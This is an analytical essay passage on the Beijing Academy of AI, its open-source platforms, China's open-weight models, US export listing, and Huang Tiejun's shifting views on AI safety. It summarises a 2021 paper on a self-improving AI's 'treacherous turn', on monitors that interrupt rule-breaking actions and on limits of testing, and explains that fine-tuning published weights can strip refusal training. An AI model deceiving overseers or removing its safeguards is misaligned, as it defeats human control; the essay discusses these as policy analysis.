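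In March 2025, two years after FlagOpen's launch, five researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote that China still lacked a neutral, professional platform for open collaboration on large models. Their paper, *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu et al., 2025), proposed a new foundation built around DeepSeek, which suggests that FlagOpen had not filled the gap. It also pointed out that Chinese open source depends heavily on foreign infrastructure, including PyTorch and the American code-sharing site GitHub. FlagOS supports more kinds of chips, but it too is built around PyTorch and Triton.

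### The models that became the common base

Companies supplied the models that most developers now build on. Long and colleagues wrote that newer firms such as DeepSeek had already set the de facto standard for Chinese models. 贾 (2026) reports in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* that Alibaba has released more than 470 Qwen models, with over 4 billion downloads. BAAI had released more than 200 models by June 2026, with over a billion downloads. FlagOS had about 375,000 downloads. These counts include automated and repeated downloads, so they exaggerate the number of users, but the order of the three is clear enough.

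In July 2026 Moonshot, whose founder had worked on Wudao, released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far at 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and three of its training methods, according to CCTV's *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026).

By Huang's standard, K3 is closer to Android than to Linux, because one company trained it and decided what to publish. Wang Tiezhen, who used to manage Hugging Face's Asia-Pacific work, said in DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026) that many companies treat code similarly, developing in private for a week, then posting the result in a batch and calling it open source.

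BAAI has adjusted to this by putting more effort into tools, evaluation and infrastructure such as FlagOpen instead of trying to build the best single model, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Much of the work on FlagOS now goes into making the companies' models run on more chips. FlagOS has competition even in this work. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran on Huawei's and Cambricon's chips on the day of its release, with no mention of FlagOS in Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Lin told 高 that the main obstacle for FlagOS was that few people outside a small circle knew what it could do.

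FlagOpen did not become the Linux of large models, and neither did anything else in the sense Huang meant. FlagOS could still become a common layer between models and chips, which is closer to what Linux does in a computer.

### The Chinese case for closed models

Robin Li, the head of Baidu, rejected the comparison with Linux in an internal speech that Chinese media reported in April 2024. He said that open models do not improve through contributions from many people, as Linux and Android did, and that closed models would stay ahead.

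Zheng and Li (2025), in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models*, make the case more fully. The developer of a closed model controls its data and learns from customers' feedback, which improves the model and attracts more customers. It can design chips and software to fit each other, as Google does, and control which version its customers use. Sales pay for the next model. Releasing a model openly gives up part of this income, and malicious users can exploit the weights.

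They reply that outsiders cannot properly examine a closed model, that customers come to depend on one supplier, and that companies tend to innovate more slowly once their position is secure. They do not recommend either approach for everyone.

Li's forecast has held up poorly. Baidu itself released open models in 2025, and by mid-2026 Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself, according to 陈 (2026) in *大模型产业的开源与闭源之争*. But Li was largely right about the limited role of outside contributors. These models caught up because well-funded companies trained them and then released them for free, not because a community built them.

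That leaves open models dependent on the companies' willingness to keep paying. Wang Tiezhen asked in 2026 whether open models were going through their darkest hour. He said closed competitors were cutting costs and open models had become too large for ordinary developers to run. An early one ran on a single gaming card, while the latest need a rented server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. He thought the existing open models were already good enough and that their makers urgently needed to work out how to earn money. Public funding gives BAAI some protection from this problem, which is a good reason for an institute like it to maintain shared tools but a weaker reason to expect it to pay for another model the size of K3.

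### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List on 25 March 2025, one of 80 additions that day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The department accused BAAI and 11 other organisations of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex", according to Inquirer's *US slaps trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*.

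BAAI said it was shocked that the United States had listed a "private non-profit scientific research institution" without any factual basis, and asked for the decision to be withdrawn, according to Value the Markets' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. BAAI is state-backed, so "private" is an odd description. In a statement reported by Cheng (2025) in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, BAAI also defended itself by saying that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international discussions of AI safety. Public access does not rebut the American charge, because armies can download open models too.

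The listing has had little visible effect on BAAI's open-source work. American export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can download for free, so BAAI can still use PyTorch and publish its own code. The FlagOS team still posts adapted models on Hugging Face, an American company's site, and speakers from Red Hat and the Linux Foundation joined BAAI at the Shanghai forum sixteen months after the decision. The Wire China (2025) predicted that the damage would be to international cooperation on AI risks.

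The listing does make it harder for BAAI to buy American chips, although earlier export controls had already kept Nvidia's best ones from Chinese buyers. The listing gives BAAI another reason to make Chinese chips easier to use, which it had been working on since FlagPerf.

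## Safety: Huang's position and what observers say

Huang was writing about the dangers of advanced AI before BAAI existed. His mostly hopeful article on the "superbrain" appeared in China Reading Weekly (中华读书报) in January 2015. He pointed out that machines could run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve their own design, and predicted that by 2025 people would know whether machines could surpass them. According to Logogram, Huang hoped a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity would escape its physical limits by merging into the superbrain's evolution. He wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen" and admitted that he might be too optimistic.

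### The 2021 paper on AGI

Huang was more worried by 2021, when he and six colleagues published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu et al., 2021) in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They complained that Chinese researchers and companies concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to making AGI safe. Huang was the sixth of seven authors, so the paper is weaker evidence of his views than his speeches are.

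Liu and colleagues traced the risks to three sources. One is that nobody can explain how the models reach their answers. Doctors can count how often a diagnostic system is right, but they can't tell which facts about a patient it relied on, or whether noise in the data changed the result. Another is unreliable algorithms and hardware. A European launch failed because the rocket's software produced a number too large for the hardware to store, and a false assumption in trading software contributed to a sudden crash on Wall Street.

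The third source, "uncontrollability of consciousness", is the most speculative. People design the first version of a self-improving AI, but the AI may then design its own rules for further improvement more efficiently than people could. After enough rounds, people would no longer understand it and might not know whether it would still obey them. A weak system may follow orders only because people can control it, then stop once it is strong enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

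Liu and colleagues argued that ordinary testing is less reliable if an AI can choose its own strategy, because good behaviour early in development is weak evidence of how it will behave later. They proposed explicit rules for each action, because the reasoning behind the actions is too complex to restrict directly. A separate monitoring system would watch the sequence of actions and interrupt any that broke the rules.

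They also wanted to give AI good motives, but found problems with every method. A machine told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. A rule against harming humans needs definitions of "harm" and "human", and the designers would have to get the whole set of rules right the first time. They end the paper by warning that if AI reaches an "intelligence explosion", in which it rapidly improves itself, the default result is certain catastrophe. They didn't recommend abandoning AGI, but wanted researchers to design a controlled explosion, with starting conditions that would keep the result acceptable to people.

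Logogram calls the paper one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers, but finds it rambling and in places confused. For example, the paper recommends developing human-like consciousness in AI, but elsewhere treats consciousness as what makes AI dangerous. It also suggests that evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random, score them and keep the best, are a feasible way to give machines human values, but says in the next paragraph that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and could work only in a full simulation of the brain.

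These criticisms are fair, and they apply mainly to the proposed solutions. The account of the dangers is clearer, and the point about testing is a serious objection to some of what Huang said later.

### The pause and the shield

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Huang signed the letter less than a month after BAAI launched FlagOpen. The pause would have had little effect on BAAI, since the Aquila models it released that June had only 7 billion parameters.

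Around this time Huang distinguished sudden dangers that alert everyone at once, like the first atomic bomb, from those that build up slowly and are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertilisers. He put the flood of poor AI-generated text in the second group. He also said AI was frightening because it learned almost everything and ran thousands of times faster than people. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything a person could, and asked what would be left for people to do.

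By mid-2025 Huang was arguing for faster work on defences instead of slower work on AI. Asked in an interview whether this was a contradiction, he said that nobody should blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that the answer is to build stronger shields. The Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, literally means "spear-shield".

Logogram objects that this doesn't fit with Huang's support for the pause, which he showed no sign of regretting. Even if a six-month pause doesn't blunt the spear, it interrupts the sharpening. Huang even claimed in the same interview that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible, because OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model.

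The two positions are compatible if a pause is meant to give people building defences time to catch up. The 2023 letter made roughly that argument, asking laboratories to use the six months to agree on safety procedures. But Huang's 2025 answer rejected slowing down in general, and he gave no reason to think defences would catch up while the models kept improving. His own 2021 paper described how hard this can be with faked videos. It said that people who detect them can beat the people who make them only by keeping a technical lead, and that new forgery methods had already made detection harder.

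### Can people control AI?

At BAAI's conference on 12 June 2026, Huang spoke on stage with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. They discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and how people could limit the risks and make sure that the technology benefits humanity. Huang replied that words such as "control" and "ensure" were unrealistic, according to *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (2026), a report in China Youth Daily. He expected the future world to be a complex system of people and huge numbers of agents, held together by new kinds of agreement and cooperation. He also said that agents are black boxes, just as people are.

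The next day he sounded much more confident. 智东西 asked how robots would deal with situations they could not predict, and Huang said developers would never let machines do as they pleased. People could monitor what a robot perceived, how it moved and how its internal state changed, and they could step in at every computation, as if stopping a person before they acted. He said a robot's intentions would be completely transparent and it would have no deep ideas such as attacking someone on its own initiative.

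Part of the difference comes from the question. A factory robot has an operator who can cut its power without understanding how it makes decisions, while millions of agents belonging to different people have no common off switch. The rules and interruptions Huang described for robots also resemble those in the 2021 paper.

But a robot's intentions cannot be completely transparent if the network that controls it is a black box. Engineers can record every number inside the network and still not know what it is planning, which is the problem the 2021 paper put first. People also cannot check each computation in a system that runs thousands of times faster than they do, so they would have to trust another program to do the checking. Huang's assurance is therefore reasonable for a robot's movements but much less so for its plans.

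According to 智东西's summary of the same interview, Huang also called self-improving AI "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控). He didn't want people to exaggerate the danger. He thought AI was not yet conscious in the narrow human sense, though it already behaved like something conscious. He said AI needs electricity and people need food, so the two might be able to coexist rationally.

The argument about electricity and food is weak because farms, homes and hospitals need electricity too, so people and AI could easily end up competing for it. On stage Huang had offered another reason for hope, comparing people to parents and AI to their child. He said the two would come into conflict but nothing could separate them. 任 reports that Wang did not entirely agree and warned against human arrogance, pointing out that people had also feared fire when they first used it. Parents can usually give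 up control safely because their children share human feelings and learn human customs. Huang's comparison assumes that AI would have human values too, but in the 2021 paper he and his colleagues treated giving AI those values as an unsolved problem.

Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, starts from a similar view but reaches a stricter conclusion. He argues that intelligent machines need some freedom and so cannot obey people completely. He also says that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and should restrict and regulate such machines, according to Logogram.

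### What BAAI has done about safety

Huang has said that people should invest as much in addressing AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted that they would. According to Logogram, BAAI shows little sign of following this advice and "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research". The essay compares BAAI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, whose director, Zhou Bowen, also wants safety to keep pace with capability. Zhou's laboratory has produced much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

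The test for made-up answers in BAAI's FlagEval measures reliability more than danger. In June 2026 BAAI released an agent that identifies harmful proteins, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). The agent is much closer to one of Huang's shields, because BAAI also develops AI for drug discovery, and similar methods could help someone design a toxin.

BAAI's conferences have done more to bring safety researchers together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video at a safety forum during the 2023 conference. In his opening talk at the 2026 conference, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie argued for formal methods, in which engineers write an exact specification, then a program, then a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. He thought AI would eventually write many of these proofs. He also predicted that machine intelligence would surpass humans and run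 the world by 2050.

A proof can rule out errors that the specification covers. Engineers still have to decide what to specify, and nobody has an exact definition of "harm" for them to use, as noted in the 2021 paper.

BAAI also helped organise a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. If Huang is right that self-improving AI is feasible but not controllable, this red line is among the most important and the hardest to enforce. BAAI also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety.

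This is useful work, especially because Chinese and American laboratories have so little contact. It doesn't refute Logogram's criticism, which was about research. But Huang's concern is probably sincere. Logogram suspects that some Chinese scientists talk about safety mainly to look farsighted, and thinks this is most likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Huang's interest goes back to 2015, and he has mostly expressed it in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so he probably wasn't trying to reassure foreigners.

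### The safety case against open weights

BAAI's policy on openness matters for safety as well as business. Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights until refusals become likely. Anyone who has the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it answers such requests. They can also run the model without any separate filter the developer used to check its answers.

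A company that sells access through an API can record requests, block a customer and correct a fault for everyone at once, but one that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies that other people run. The publisher may not know who has those copies, and releasing a safer version does not delete the old one.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learns it. But developers rarely manage to remove everything. Alibaba's team for M6-10T, a ten-trillion-parameter model, worked hard to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography, but admitted that it often could not eliminate them entirely. Ding and Xiao report that the team recommended limiting access to models not trained on widely used public datasets. Even with a perfect filter, a user could later fine-tune the model on the missing material.

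Huang does not appear to have answered this objection in public, and some of his other positions do little to address it. His assurance about robots depends on whoever runs the machine wanting to monitor it, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can switch the monitoring off. A pause would stop new training but leave the published models in circulation.

The shield argument is the best available reply. If attackers will get capable models anyway, by theft or from another country, open release at least gives defenders the same tools. A hospital or a small software company could use an open model to look for weaknesses in its own systems without sending private data to a supplier. This protects them only if they fix those weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Attackers need only one unfixed weakness, and many organisations are slow to install even free security updates.

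### The safety case for open weights

Open weights let outsiders examine a model instead of relying on its developer's account. They can test it as often as they like, measure what happens inside it and repeat one another's experiments. The 2021 paper treated explaining models as a foundation of safe AGI, and researchers outside the big companies can do far more of this work when they have the weights. But outside testers can't prove that a model will never fail, and when they do find a failure, the people who most need the warning may go on using the old version.

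Wider access also matters to people whom a supplier refuses to serve. OpenAI did not offer its API in China. An unnamed BAAI expert cited by Ding and Xiao warned that if language models became a strategic resource, such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade". The expert compared the development of large models to an arms race and said that BAAI had a "duty" to release its own. This is an argument more for independence from American companies than for safety. Developers in an arms race have a reason to hurry, which makes them more likely to neglect testing.

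A related argument is that open weights prevent a few companies from deciding what everyone else may do with AI. The argument is persuasive about using models, since customers can keep a downloaded model even if its maker raises prices or changes the rules, but less so about developing them, because the few organisations able to train the largest models still decide what to release.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues came close to making a safety argument for openness when they wrote that international cooperation and shared research would improve the world's ability to deal with emergencies. But a laboratory can share research, such as a method for detecting deception in a model or a description of a dangerous failure, without releasing model weights that anyone could misuse.

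### How Chinese developers handled access

Ding and Xiao's study of 26 Chinese models is rare evidence of what developers did in practice. They found that the papers or announcements for 12 of the models, about half, discussed ethics or governance. Clark had written in 2021 that Chinese research papers typically left out such discussions. Ding and Xiao concluded that this impression was out of date, but warned against taking the developers' statements at face value.

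Most of the discussion was about bias, misuse and the energy used in training. The Yuan 1.0 team at the server maker Inspur published examples of its language model producing sexist text when prompted with sexist opinions. The Wen Lan 2.0 team, whose model was part of Wudao 2.0, warned that such models could learn human prejudices and become better at producing fake news. These problems are real but much narrower than the ones in Huang's 2021 paper.

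Ding and Xiao also applied to use four Chinese models or platforms that were open to the public in January 2023. The user agreements banned harmful content and disclaimed developers' responsibility for what the models produced. Applicants for GLM-130B, which Tsinghua, BAAI and Zhipu had developed together, and for Yuan 1.0 had to describe their background and intended use. BAAI's own Wudao platform and Baidu's platform did not require this.

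BAAI was therefore involved in a fairly strict system and a loose one at the same time. Ding and Xiao thought the restrictions were probably due to worry about misuse. Screening makes sense for downloads because the developer cannot take the weights back once an applicant has them. But it relies on applicants telling the truth and on nobody passing on a copy.

With FlagOpen, BAAI moved towards releases that anyone can download. This posed little risk for most of its models. BGE, the most popular, does not generate text, so it cannot give harmful instructions. The Aquila models, which do generate text, were far weaker than the best models of 2023.

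### Whether open release will last

The risk is greater now that some open models match leading closed ones. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek decide what safeguards these models have and whether to publish them. Through FlagOS, BAAI helps these models run on more chips, which helps both legitimate users and anyone who wants to misuse them. In a 2021 paper, Huang called for safety standards covering the design, training and operation of AGI. BAAI could apply that idea to FlagOS by testing a model for dangerous abilities before adapting it, although refusing to adapt a model would only slow a determined user.

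Reports in 2026 suggested that China itself might limit access to its open models. Limits could affect only future releases, since users around the world already have copies of the current ones. Restricting foreign users might protect China's technical lead, but it would not prevent misuse inside the country. Requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities before publishing weights would address the safety problem more directly.

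Wang Tiezhen has doubts about how the makers of open models will earn money, and the consensus in favour of open weights may end for that reason before it ends over safety. If the companies stopped publishing their best models, misuse would become easier to prevent, but independent researchers could no longer examine those models. Huang has argued for both openness and stronger defences, but has not said which he would choose when the two conflict.
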